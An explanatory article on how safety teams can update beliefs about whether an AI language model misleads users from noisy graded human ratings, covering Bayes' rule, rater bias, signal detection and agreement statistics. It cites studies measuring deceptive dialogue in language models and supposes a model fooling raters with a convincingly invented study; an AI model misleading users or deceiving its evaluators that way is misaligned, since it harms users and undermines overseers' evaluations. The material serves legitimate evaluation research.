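# Updating beliefs about AI behaviour from noisy, graded human ratings

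## What does it mean to update a belief about a model from people's ratings?

Developers and outside researchers often want to know whether an AI language model misleads its users. No simple program can count such behaviour, because a model can mislead without stating anything false, by leaving out an important fact or expressing more certainty than the evidence supports. Teams therefore ask people, called raters, to read what the model wrote and grade it on a scale. The grades are imperfect evidence because raters make mistakes, use the scale differently and sometimes share the same errors. Working out how far the grades should change a team's opinion takes probability theory, with help from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's traits and judgements.

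A safety team might suspect that a model misleads its users. To check, the team could collect transcripts of the model's conversations and ask raters to grade each one from 1 (not misleading) to 5 (seriously misleading). *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar study, in which 20 people graded 60 dialogues between language models from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The dialogues came from four tasks. In one of them, a model played a house seller trying to persuade a buyer to come to a showing.

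The team has to define "misleading" before anyone grades, and researchers' definitions differ enough to change the results. Abdulhai and colleagues favour a measure they call belief misalignment, which is how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the facts. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, count a response as deceptive only if it misleads to serve some aim other than informing the user truthfully, and they exclude ordinary errors. So a model that gives the wrong size for a house by honest mistake scores badly on belief misalignment but isn't deceptive by Asad and colleagues' definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the choice of an explicit definition "systematization", and warn that without one, raters fall back on their own understandings, which may contradict each other. In the running example, a transcript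 is misleading if a reasonable user would come away with a false belief about something that matters to them, whatever the model's aim.

### A claim about a transcript and a claim about the model

The team could be asking about a transcript-level claim, that a particular transcript is misleading, or a model-level claim, that the model misleads in more than a given share of its conversations, such as 5%. A grade is direct evidence about the transcript the rater read. It is evidence about the model only through that transcript, and only if the team knows how it picked the transcripts. Fifty conversations that a tester chose because they looked suspicious could all be misleading even if the model is honest in almost all its other conversations. Wallach and colleagues make the general point that the population of outputs and the method of sampling from it determine whether measurements generalise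 beyond the outputs at hand, and to what.

Published results often describe a model's behaviour with a simple proportion of its transcripts. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, gives each of seven models 720 tasks and defines a model's "deception rate" as the share of its responses classified as deceptive. This calculation treats every label as correct. The rate also describes only those 720 tasks and may differ from the rate among a company's customers.

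Two people can agree on how likely a single transcript is to be misleading but disagree about how often the model misleads. Suppose Team A and Team B both think a randomly drawn transcript has a 10% chance of being misleading. Team A is certain that the model misleads in exactly one conversation in ten. Team B thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden defect makes the model mislead every time, and a 90% chance that it never misleads. Team A is therefore certain that the model misleads in more than 5% of conversations, while Team B is only 10% confident of this. One proven case of misleading would not change Team A's view of the model, but it would make Team B certain of the defect.

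### Credence, prior and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. The credence a person holds before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a disagreement among philosophers about where priors should come from. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which for many of them means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. In the running example, the team uses a prior of 10% that a transcript is misleading, because it found about one misleading transcript in ten in earlier audits. Without that reason to start lower, an even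 spread over "misleading" and "not misleading" would give a prior of 50%.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% is 0.10 / 0.90, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The posterior probability of "misleading" is its prior times the probability of the grade given "misleading", divided by the overall probability of that grade. The posterior probability of "not misleading" has the same form and divisor. Dividing the first posterior by the second cancels the divisor and gives the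 rule above.

To use it, the team needs to know how raters behave in each case. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| True state of the transcript | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Not misleading | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For a grade of 4, the rule gives 1/9 × 0.35/0.10 ≈ 0.39, which is a credence of about 28%.

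The 0.35 in the table is the probability that a rater gives a 4 if the transcript is misleading, which is easy to confuse with the probability that the transcript is misleading if a rater gives a 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example of how much two such probabilities can differ. Of the Americans who died in 2000, 57% were 75 or older, but 8.2% of Americans aged 75 or older died that year. The same entry notes that people with different priors can still agree on the likelihoods, which are often easier to establish. A sceptic and an alarmist on the safety team could both accept the table and end with different credences, and they would know that their disagreement came entirely from their priors.

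The Dawid–Skene model of 1979 uses tables like this one. Every item has a true class that nobody observes, and a rating is a random draw from the table row for that class. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) presents a software implementation of the model. The running example is simpler because all raters share one table, whereas Dawid and Skene gave each rater a separate one. Their model also has as many true classes as possible ratings, while the example has only two true states for five grades.

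### Random error, individual bias and shared error

A team that distrusts a single grade usually asks more people and averages their grades. Whether that helps depends on why the grades are wrong.

Random error is a mistake that the same rater might not repeat. For example, a tired rater might give a 2 where they would have given a 4 if rested. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of a book on errors of judgement, calls this "occasion noise" and illustrates it with a judge whose sentences vary with mood and haste.

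Steady individual bias stays with a rater from one transcript to the next. The most familiar form is strictness, a tendency to judge more harshly than others do. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) also describes centrality, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two raters graded the trustworthiness of the same 180 AI-written texts, averaging 3.53 and 2.75. The grades had a standard deviation of about 1.27, so random slips would shift an average over 180 texts by only about a tenth of a point, and the gap of 0.78 has to come from the raters themselves. Strictness alone doesn't explain the gap, because their disagreement was concentrated in the middle and upper part of the scale.

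Shared error shifts raters' scores in the same direction on the same transcript. For example, if the instructions don't mention omissions, raters who follow them may all pass a transcript that misleads by leaving something out.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models judges whose errors have these parts and works out how averaging their ratings affects each part. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, so the average of twelve judges has 0.29 times the random error of one. Individual biases also shrink if they are unrelated, because lenient raters offset strict ones. Averaging does not reduce errors that the judges share. In Arbuzov's example, a grant panel grows from three members to twelve. If all twelve had the same training, the larger panel keeps almost all of their shared bias.

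The grades being averaged have to come from different raters of the same transcript. A strict rater is as strict on the thousandth transcript as on the first, and if only one person rates each transcript, each grade includes that rater's full bias.

Writers use "bias" and "noise" differently. Arbuzov points out that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors use "bias" only for error common to all judges, and count one judge's lasting strictness as a kind of noise. A claim that "noise averages out" may or may not include individual bias, depending on the writer.

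### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently the same rater on another day, or a different rater, would give the same answer. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure it. Validity is how well the answers track the behaviour being rated. Random error lowers reliability, and individual bias lowers agreement between raters. But raters who make the same mistake agree with each other, so shared error can leave agreement unchanged or even raise it.

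*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives an example from tests in which AI agents serve simulated customers, who can be poor stand-ins for real speakers of African American Vernacular English. A panel could agree perfectly on how well an agent served these simulated customers and still have a distorted picture of the service that real people get.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared consistency with accuracy, using language models under various prompts as the raters. Their ratings were highly consistent from one symptom to the next (the median Cronbach's alpha was 0.91, where 1 is perfect consistency), but across raters this consistency had a correlation of only 0.02 with how accurately they identified depression. A model can rate every symptom from one overall impression, whether or not that impression is right. Raters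 whose scores stayed steady when the researchers reworded the prompt tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71. So consistency can be evidence of validity, but this depends on what kind of consistency it is. The correlations may well differ for human raters.

In the running example, validity is the difference between the two rows of the table. Suppose the raters grade rudeness by mistake, and rudeness has nothing to do with misleading. Even if their grades were perfectly repeatable, the two rows would be identical and every likelihood ratio would be 1, so the team's estimate would stay at 10% however many grades it collected.

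### Conditional independence

When a transcript has several grades, the team needs to know how they relate to each other. The simplest assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the transcript's true state is known, one rater's grade gives no further information about another's.

Suppose two laboratories test separate blood samples from one patient for an infection. If we don't know whether the patient is infected, a positive result from one laboratory makes a positive result from the other more likely. Once we know, the first result no longer helps us predict the second, provided that the laboratories make errors independently. If both used the same contaminated batch of test chemicals, a false positive at one would make a false positive at the other more likely.

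Raters who satisfy the assumption will still tend to agree, because they are responding to the same transcript. In the table, a rater gives a 4 or a 5 to a misleading transcript with probability 0.65 and to any other with probability 0.15. If a tenth of transcripts are misleading, the chance that a given rater will award a 4 or a 5 is 20%, rising to 31% if another rater has already done so. The assumption rules out any further link between their ratings, so two raters both give a 4 or a 5 to a misleading transcript with probability 0.65 × 0.65, about 0.42, and to one that is not misleading with probability 0.15 × 0.15, about 0.02. Pullin and colleagues' software likewise multiplies the raters' probabilities within each true class.

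Raters who never confer can still violate the independence assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes this point about voters, who can err together without influencing each other because they share evidence, concepts or distracting surroundings. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) applies the point to courtrooms. Jurors observe the same body of evidence rather than guilt or innocence itself, so if that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them.

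Raters are in the same position, since they see the transcript and not the facts behind it. If the model cites an invented study convincingly, five raters may each give the transcript a 1. A team that multiplies their probabilities as though they were independent will then count one successful deception as five pieces of evidence for honesty.

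## How far should a single graded rating move a credence?

When a transcript has only one grade, the team can apply Bayes' rule directly, without considering how different raters' errors are related. Dividing the two rows of the running table gives a likelihood ratio for each grade, which the team can use to update the prior of 10%.

| Grade | Probability if misleading | Probability if not misleading | Likelihood ratio | Credence, from a prior of 10% |
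|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 12.9% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |

A grade of 4 out of 5 describes how misleading the transcript seemed to the rater, not an 80% probability that it is misleading. A rater who is certain that a transcript is slightly misleading might give it a 2. Moving the team's credence from 10% to 80% would take a likelihood ratio of 36, six times that of the highest grade. A 4 would justify 80% only if the team's credence had already been about 53%. Similarly, treating a 1 out of 5 as a 20% probability would double the prior, although a 1 is the best evidence a rater can give that a transcript is not misleading.

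The middle grade has almost no effect, because raters give a 3 to misleading transcripts only slightly more often than to the others (20% and 15% of the time). Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, gives a way to measure this. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The information in a test result is the average drop in surprise it causes, weighted by the updated probabilities. By this measure, a 5 gives the team 0.45 bits about the transcript and a 3 gives 0.006, about seventy times less.

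Even after a 5, the transcript is more likely than not to be fine. Transcripts that are not misleading outnumber misleading ones nine to one, so their occasional 5s make up more than half of all 5s. If a closer investigation clears the transcript, that doesn't show that the team was wrong to raise its credence. Benish describes a patient whose probability of cancer rises from 5% to 30% after a screening test, then falls to 1% after a more definitive test. The screening test correctly placed the patient in a group in which 30% have cancer, and this patient is almost certainly among the 70% who don't.

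*Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, points out that a likelihood ratio has the advantage of not depending on how common the condition is. If the team audits a better model and starts from a prior of 1%, it can't reuse the 40% credence, but it can reuse the ratio of 6 for a rating of 5, which gives a credence of 5.7%. The ratio carries over only if misleading transcripts from the new model are about as blatant as those from the old one. If they are subtler, raters will give them fewer 5s, and the top row of the table will change.

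### What a flag loses

Teams often reduce grades to a yes or no, for example by flagging every transcript graded 4 or 5. In the running example, raters then flag 65% of misleading transcripts (the sensitivity) and leave 85% of the others unflagged (the specificity). A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.15 ≈ 4.3, which raises a 10% credence that the transcript is misleading to 32.5%. If the transcript isn't flagged, the ratio is 0.35/0.85 ≈ 0.41, which lowers the credence from 10% to 4.4%.

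The flag distorts credences most for unflagged transcripts. A 1 and a 3 both end up at 4.4%, although the grades themselves justify 1.4% and 12.9%. For a 3, the credence falls from 10% when it should rise slightly. The flag also removes the difference between a 4 and a 5, but this matters less because the credences they justify, 28% and 40%, are both fairly near the flag's 32.5%.

The same loss occurs in medicine. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) describes a blood sugar test for diabetes in a population where 10% have the disease. If doctors call any reading of 98 or more "positive", a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the probability of diabetes to 57%. But a reading of exactly 98 has a ratio of only 2.68, which raises the probability to 23%. A doctor who knows only that the result was positive will overestimate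 the risk for a patient who just reached the threshold, because the label also covers patients with much higher readings.

One grade on the five-point scale gives the team 0.103 bits by Benish's measure, averaged over all the grades a rater might give, out of the 0.469 bits it would need to become certain. If the team records only a flag for grades of 4 or higher, it gets 0.080 bits and loses a little under a quarter of the information. A flag for 3 or higher does slightly better (0.084), and a flag for 5s alone gives only 0.038.

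The choice of cut-off for one test can also distort the estimated accuracy of others. *Meta‐analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests with an imperfect gold standard* covers three imperfect tests, so their accuracy had to be estimated together. One of them, the Wells score, sorts patients into low, moderate and high risk of a blood clot. When the analysis assumed that the tests were conditionally independent, some of the estimates for the other two changed substantially depending on whether "moderate" counted as positive or negative. A safety team that compares human flags with an autograder's could have the same problem.

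Flags still have an advantage, because a team can estimate their ratios from less data. Suppose the team has 100 transcripts known not to be misleading. It should expect about five 5s among them but could easily get three or seven, which would put the estimated ratio for a 5 at 10 or 4.3. It should expect about fifteen flags, and a similarly ordinary range of eleven to nineteen would put the ratio for a flag between 5.9 and 3.4. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh likewise warn that the ratio for an exact test value is hard to derive without a large database. The team should therefore be careful about the ratios but still keep all five grades, because it can merge them later and can also make its estimates more stable with a model of how raters choose a grade.

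### Where the likelihoods come from

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise, supplies such a model. When a rater reads a transcript, they form an impression of how misleading it is, which we call its perceived severity. This impression varies between readings and between transcripts. Among transcripts that are not misleading, perceived severity follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among misleading transcripts, the curve has the same shape but is centred further to the right, and the two curves overlap. The rater has four cut-points along this scale, and the grade depends on which of them the impression exceeds.

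The distance between the centres, written d′, measures how well the rater can tell the two kinds of transcript apart. Signal detection theorists call it "sensitivity", but it is not the same as the share of true cases that raters flag, so "separation" is a safer name here. A team can calculate it from flags. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Then d′ is z of the share of misleading transcripts that raters flag, minus z of the share of other transcripts that they flag:

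d′ = z(0.65) − z(0.15) ≈ 0.39 + 1.04 ≈ 1.4

*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses the same calculation for a Turing test. Judges saw two answers, one from an AI and one from a person, and said which was the AI's or, in another task, which was the person's. Some judges may tend to choose whichever answer comes first, and the calculation separates that habit from their ability to tell the AI and the person apart.

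To get the probability of a grade, the team needs the area under each curve between two cut-points. Let the cut-points be −0.25, 0.5, 1.05 and 1.7, so that the rater gives a 4 when perceived severity is between 1.05 and 1.7. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve below x. For the misleading transcripts, the team first subtracts 1.4 from each cut-point, because their curve has its centre there:

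Not misleading: Φ(1.70) − Φ(1.05) = 0.955 − 0.853 = 0.102

Misleading: Φ(0.30) − Φ(−0.35) = 0.618 − 0.363 = 0.255

The likelihood ratio for a 4 is therefore 0.255/0.102 ≈ 2.5, which raises the credence from 10% to 22%. The ratios for grades 1 to 5 are 0.12, 0.46, 1.1, 2.5 and 8.6. They resemble the ratios in the table but don't match them, because the model has only five adjustable numbers (the separation and four cut-points), while the table has eight. Having fewer numbers to estimate makes the model useful when data are scarce, but its ratios will be wrong if real impressions don't follow two such curves.

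The model also explains why the middle grade is such weak evidence. The curves cross at 0.7, halfway between their centres, where an impression is equally likely for either kind of transcript, so the likelihood ratio is 1. That point lies between the cut-points for a 3. If the rater had placed the cut-points elsewhere, a different grade would be uninformative.

In this model, strictness is a shift of the cut-points. A rater whose cut-points are all 0.5 lower, but who can tell the transcripts apart equally well, gives a 4 to 22% of misleading transcripts and to 18% of the others. That is a ratio of 1.3, so a 4 from this rater raises the credence from 10% to 12%. A team that used the ordinary ratios would raise its credence too far after one of this rater's 4s.

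Statisticians call a model with a normal curve and cut-points an ordinal probit model. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, apply one to people's grades of how relevant a web page is to a search, also from 1 to 5. They assume that each item has a true value on a continuous scale, rather than one of two states. A rater's impression is the true value plus random error, which is larger for less expert raters and for harder items. The cut-points are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so a page whose true relevance is 3.2 gets a 4 when the rater's impression falls between 3.5 and 4.5. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, this happens 29% of the time.

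A continuous scale suits misleadingness fairly well, since transcripts can be a little misleading or very misleading. But Lakshminarayanan and Teh use the same cut-points for every rater. They explain that if each rater had separate cut-points, the data would no longer determine the scale of the true values. Their model therefore lets raters differ in precision but not in strictness. Learning raters' habits from their grades is a separate problem, and it is harder when nobody knows the true answers.

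### Doubt about the rater

Lakshminarayanan and Teh also allow for raters who answer without looking at the item. In their model, each rater has their own probability of giving a grade unrelated to the item, and in their experiments such grades are spread evenly over the scale. The team can use the same idea to work out how much doubt about a rater should weaken its update.

Suppose that 20% of all ratings are random clicks, each equally likely to land on any of the five grades, and that the table describes the other 80%. The probability of a 5 is then:

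If misleading: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28

If not misleading: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08

The likelihood ratio for a 5 falls from 6 to 3.5, so a 5 now raises the credence to 28% instead of 40%. A 5 that may be a random click is as strong evidence as a 4 from someone who certainly read the transcript. The other grades weaken too, with the ratio for a 4 falling from 3.5 to 2.7 and the ratio for a 1 rising from 0.125 to 0.22.

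A rating of 5 should raise the team's credence that a transcript is misleading to 28%. Out of 1,000 transcripts, 100 are misleading, and they receive 24 genuine 5s and 4 random ones. The other 900 receive 36 genuine 5s and 36 random ones. That makes 100 transcripts with a 5, of which 28 are misleading. Averaging the likelihood ratios, 6 for a genuine 5 and 1 for a random click, would give 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 and a credence of 36%, which is too high.

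The shortcut fails because it applies the overall rate of random clicks, 20%, to the fives. Attentive raters seldom give a 5, so 40 of the 100 fives are random clicks. A 5 is therefore evidence about the rater as well as about the transcript. Averaging the likelihoods accounts for this because it weights each kind of rater by how often they would give that grade. The team can reach the same 28% by averaging credences, but only with the updated weights: 60% × 40% for the genuine fives, plus 40% × 10% for the random clicks, which carry no information and so leave the credence at its prior.

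Random clicks also limit how far any single grade can move a credence. If every rater were attentive, always gave a 5 to misleading transcripts and never gave one to the others, a 5 would prove that a transcript was misleading. If 20% of the clicks were random, the ratio for a 5 would be 0.84/0.04 = 21, and a 5 could raise a credence of 10% only to 70%.

The team may not be sure that the share of random clicks is exactly 20%. For a single grade, this uncertainty makes no difference as long as the team's mean estimate is 20%. If it thinks that 10% and 30% are equally likely, the averaged likelihoods are still 0.28 and 0.08. The uncertainty matters when the same person grades many transcripts, because their earlier grades are evidence of whether they are paying attention.

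### Jeffrey conditioning and virtual evidence

Some teams ask raters for a probability instead of a grade, because a probability is already in the form the team wants. But a rater's probability can mean two different things, and there are two rules for handling it.

Bayes' rule as used so far assumes that the team is certain of its evidence. It knows that the rater gave a 4, even if it doubts the rater. Sometimes people learn something without becoming certain of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a gambler knows that the horse Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. Dark clouds make the gambler more confident that the course will be muddy, though not certain, and therefore more confident that Mudrunner will win. Jeffrey's rule, now known as Jeffrey conditioning, says how much more confident. For a hypothesis H and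 an uncertain piece of evidence E:

new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not-E) × new P(not-E)

Suppose one transcript in fifteen cites an invented study. Of those transcripts, 80% are misleading, compared with 5% of the rest, which gives the usual overall rate of 10%. A rater searches for the study cited in one transcript, doesn't find it, and reports being 70% sure that it is invented. By Jeffrey's rule, the credence that the transcript is misleading becomes 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.575, or about 58%.

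The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different method, virtual evidence, in 1988. The team uses the rating only as a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the rater's finding favours an invented study, and does not adopt 70% as its new probability that the study is invented. If "70%" means that the failed search favours an invented study by 7 to 3, the team multiplies its prior odds of 1 to 14 by 7/3 and gets 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. The credence that the transcript is misleading is then 0.80 × 1/7 + 0.05 × 6/7, or about 16%.

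So the same report leads to a credence of 58% or 16%, depending on the method. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) finds a similar gap in a medical example. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of people without the disease. Someone who read the result in poor light is 80% sure it was positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease, and Pearl's method gives 3%.

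The two rules take different inputs, so neither is wrong in itself. In *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, Chan and Darwiche (2003) analyse both and ask how people should specify uncertain evidence. In a later passage that Jacobs quotes, they explain that Jeffrey's rule needs the belief someone ends up with, which depends on both the evidence and their prior belief, while Pearl's method needs only the strength of the evidence. Other writers label the two kinds of report "all things considered" and "nothing else considered".

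Jacobs suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits corrections to a surprising new state of affairs and that Pearl's suits the gradual improvement of an existing view, but concedes that this guidance is vague. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, give a more usable test based on taking the report literally. Jeffrey's rule applies if the person reports how probable the evidence now is, while Pearl's virtual evidence applies if they report how much better one possibility explains what they observed than another does. For example, "I've taken into account that invented studies are rare, and I'm 70% sure this is one" is a report of the first type, and "A failed search like this is about twice as likely if the study is invented" is one of the second.

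Jeffrey's rule also requires, as Munk and colleagues state, that whatever changed the probability of E left the probability of H given E unchanged. If the rater, while searching, also noticed that the model had warned the user that the study might not exist, the team could no longer assume that 80% of such transcripts are misleading.

The rules also differ when reports arrive one after another. If one rater reports 70% for the invented study and another then reports 40%, applying Jeffrey's rule twice leaves the team at 40%, and the opposite order leaves it at 70%. With virtual evidence the team multiplies the ratios, so the order doesn't matter, but multiplying assumes the raters' errors are independent. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) treats independence as the key difference between the two approaches when there are several pieces of evidence.

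### How a team can count the prior twice

Teams most often ask raters for the probability of the claim itself, in this case that the transcript is misleading. Under Jeffrey's rule, the team then adopts the rater's answer as its new credence. That is reasonable if the rater knows everything the team knows, including that only one transcript in ten is misleading, and has weighed it properly. If the team instead treats the rating as virtual evidence, it has to work out how strong the rater's evidence was, which depends on the rater's prior credence.

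| Rater's stated probability | If the rater started from 10% | If the rater started from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | ratio 6, team's credence 40% | ratio 0.67, team's credence 7% |
| 80% | ratio 36, team's credence 80% | ratio 4, team's credence 31% |

Each likelihood ratio is the rater's stated odds divided by their prior odds. A rater who moves from 10% to 40% goes from odds of 1:9 to 2:3, so the likelihood ratio is 6.

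A team that skips the division might mistake the odds of 2 to 3 implied by this rater's "40%" for a likelihood ratio and multiply its own prior odds by them. Its credence would then fall from 10% to 7%, although the rater had found fairly strong evidence that the transcript was misleading. This happens because the low prior is counted twice, first by the rater and then by the team. When the behaviour is rare, the error always pushes the credence too low, so the team will tend to dismiss genuine warnings.

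The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A rater who has never heard about the earlier audits may start from about 50%. If the team adopts this rater's 80% as its own credence, it ignores the audits, when the evidence supports only 31%. Asking raters what they assumed would help, but Jacobs notes that people are not good at taking base rates into account, so even a rater who knows the 10% figure may not have used it. The team can also check whether a rater's average probability over a random sample of transcripts is close to the true share of misleading ones. If 10% are misleading and the rater's answers average 30%, the team can't adopt them unadjusted.

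Kahn's *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) includes the correction in a formula for combining the probabilities of experts who share a prior. The formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that multiplying ratios becomes adding their logarithms. For N independent, well-calibrated experts, the combined log-odds are the sum of the experts' log-odds minus N − 1 times the prior log-odds. Each expert's probability already includes the prior, so the subtraction ensures that it is counted only once. Kahn remarks that other accounts often leave this step out. With one expert, nothing is subtracted, and the decision-maker adopts the expert's probability.

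A decision-maker can also use Kahn's model to discount an overconfident expert, by taking a weighted average of the expert's log-odds and the prior log-odds. The weight on the expert's log-odds is 1 for a well-calibrated expert, less for an overconfident one, and 0 for one whose answers are worthless. Suppose a rater who knows the 10% prior states 80%, and experience suggests a weight of one half. The strength of the rater's evidence then falls from a ratio of 36 to its square root, 6, and the team's credence becomes 40%, the same as after a 5 from an ordinary rater.

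Adopting a rater's probability as your own also makes the change hard to correct later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to Jeffrey conditioning by Jonathan Weisberg. Someone sees what looks like a red jelly bean and becomes more confident that it is red. If they then learn that the lighting is tricky, their confidence should fall. Yet learning about the lighting before they looked would not have changed their view of the bean's colour. No Jeffrey update on "the bean is red" can produce both results, because the update does not record that the new confidence depended on the lighting. Similarly, if a team replaces its 10% with a rater's 80% and later discovers that the rater was clicking at random, its calculation gives it no way to reverse the change.

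The team can avoid this problem by treating "80%" like a grade and estimating how likely raters are to give it to each kind of transcript. If raters say "80%" about 12% of misleading transcripts and 3% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 4, whatever prior the raters had in mind. The team can revise that ratio when it learns more about the rater.

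## How reliable are people who rate AI behaviour, and is their disagreement error?

The likelihood ratios in the running example come from a table of raters' error rates. Few teams have such a table, because making one requires transcripts whose true state is already known. Most studies instead report how often raters agree with each other, which requires only two grades of the same transcript. But the same raters can look reliable or unreliable depending on the statistic and how common the behaviour is, and raters can disagree without any of them being wrong.

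### What the agreement statistics compare

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters from the running example flag every transcript they would grade 4 or 5. If their errors are independent and 10% of transcripts are misleading, both raters flag 6.25% of transcripts and both pass 66.25%, so they agree on 72.5%. Each rater flags 20% of all transcripts, and two people who each flagged 20% at random, without reading any, would still agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%.

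Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.725 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.14.

AC1, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula as kappa with a different chance level. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* sets out the calculation. Each category's share of all answers is multiplied by the share of all other answers, and the chance level is the sum of these products divided by the number of categories minus one. For the flags this gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so AC1 is (0.725 − 0.32) / 0.68, or about 0.60. As answers concentrate in one category, kappa's chance level rises and AC1's falls. Gwet reasons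 that raters seldom need to guess when nearly every case is clear, so little of their agreement can be luck. AC2 is a version for ordered scales that gives partial credit for near misses.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from pairing grades at random from the whole data set. On an ordered scale, a 1 against a 5 counts as more disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing grades.

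The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats grades as numbers and measures the share of their variance that comes from differences between transcripts, rather than from differences between raters or random error. In the running example, misleading transcripts get an average grade of 3.75 and the others 2.1. When one transcript in ten is misleading, that difference accounts for 15% of the variance, so the ICC is 0.15.

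The next table applies the same raters to two batches of transcripts.

| Statistic | 10% of transcripts misleading | 50% of transcripts misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement on flags | 72.5% | 64.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| ICC of the five-point grades | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The raters are equally accurate in both batches, and a flag from one of them is equally strong evidence in either. Kappa and the ICC are higher for the second batch, while raw agreement and AC1 are higher for the first. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that, for raters with fixed sensitivity and specificity, kappa drops as a condition becomes very common while AC1 stays steadier. That result assumes that sensitivity equals specificity. In the running example they differ, and AC1 changes more than kappa does.

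Researchers often translate these numbers into words such as "moderate" or "substantial", using scales designed for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using kappa's scale for AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88 to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. The lowest kappa was 0.565, which counts as "moderate", but the AC1 for the same diagnoses was 0.757, which counts as "substantial" on the same scale.

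A low ICC means that a single grade is a noisy guide to how transcripts differ, but the grade can still be useful evidence. Under a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is "poor". The raters in the running example have an ICC well below that, yet a 5 from one of them makes the odds that a transcript is misleading six times as high.

### High agreement and low alpha on the same grades

In many safety tests most outputs are harmless, so skewed grades are common. Suppose two raters each flag five transcripts out of 100 and never pick the same one. They agree on the other 90 but disagree about every transcript that either flagged. Kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* calls this combination of high raw agreement and low or negative kappa the "kappa paradox". Kappa is the more useful measure here for a team trying to find misleading transcripts,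 because one rater's flag doesn't help predict the other's.

Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability but doesn't report a chance-corrected figure, such as kappa, or the share of replies that the clinicians marked undesirable. Agreement of 74% would mean a kappa of 0.48 if they marked half the replies undesirable, but 0.19 if they marked a fifth.

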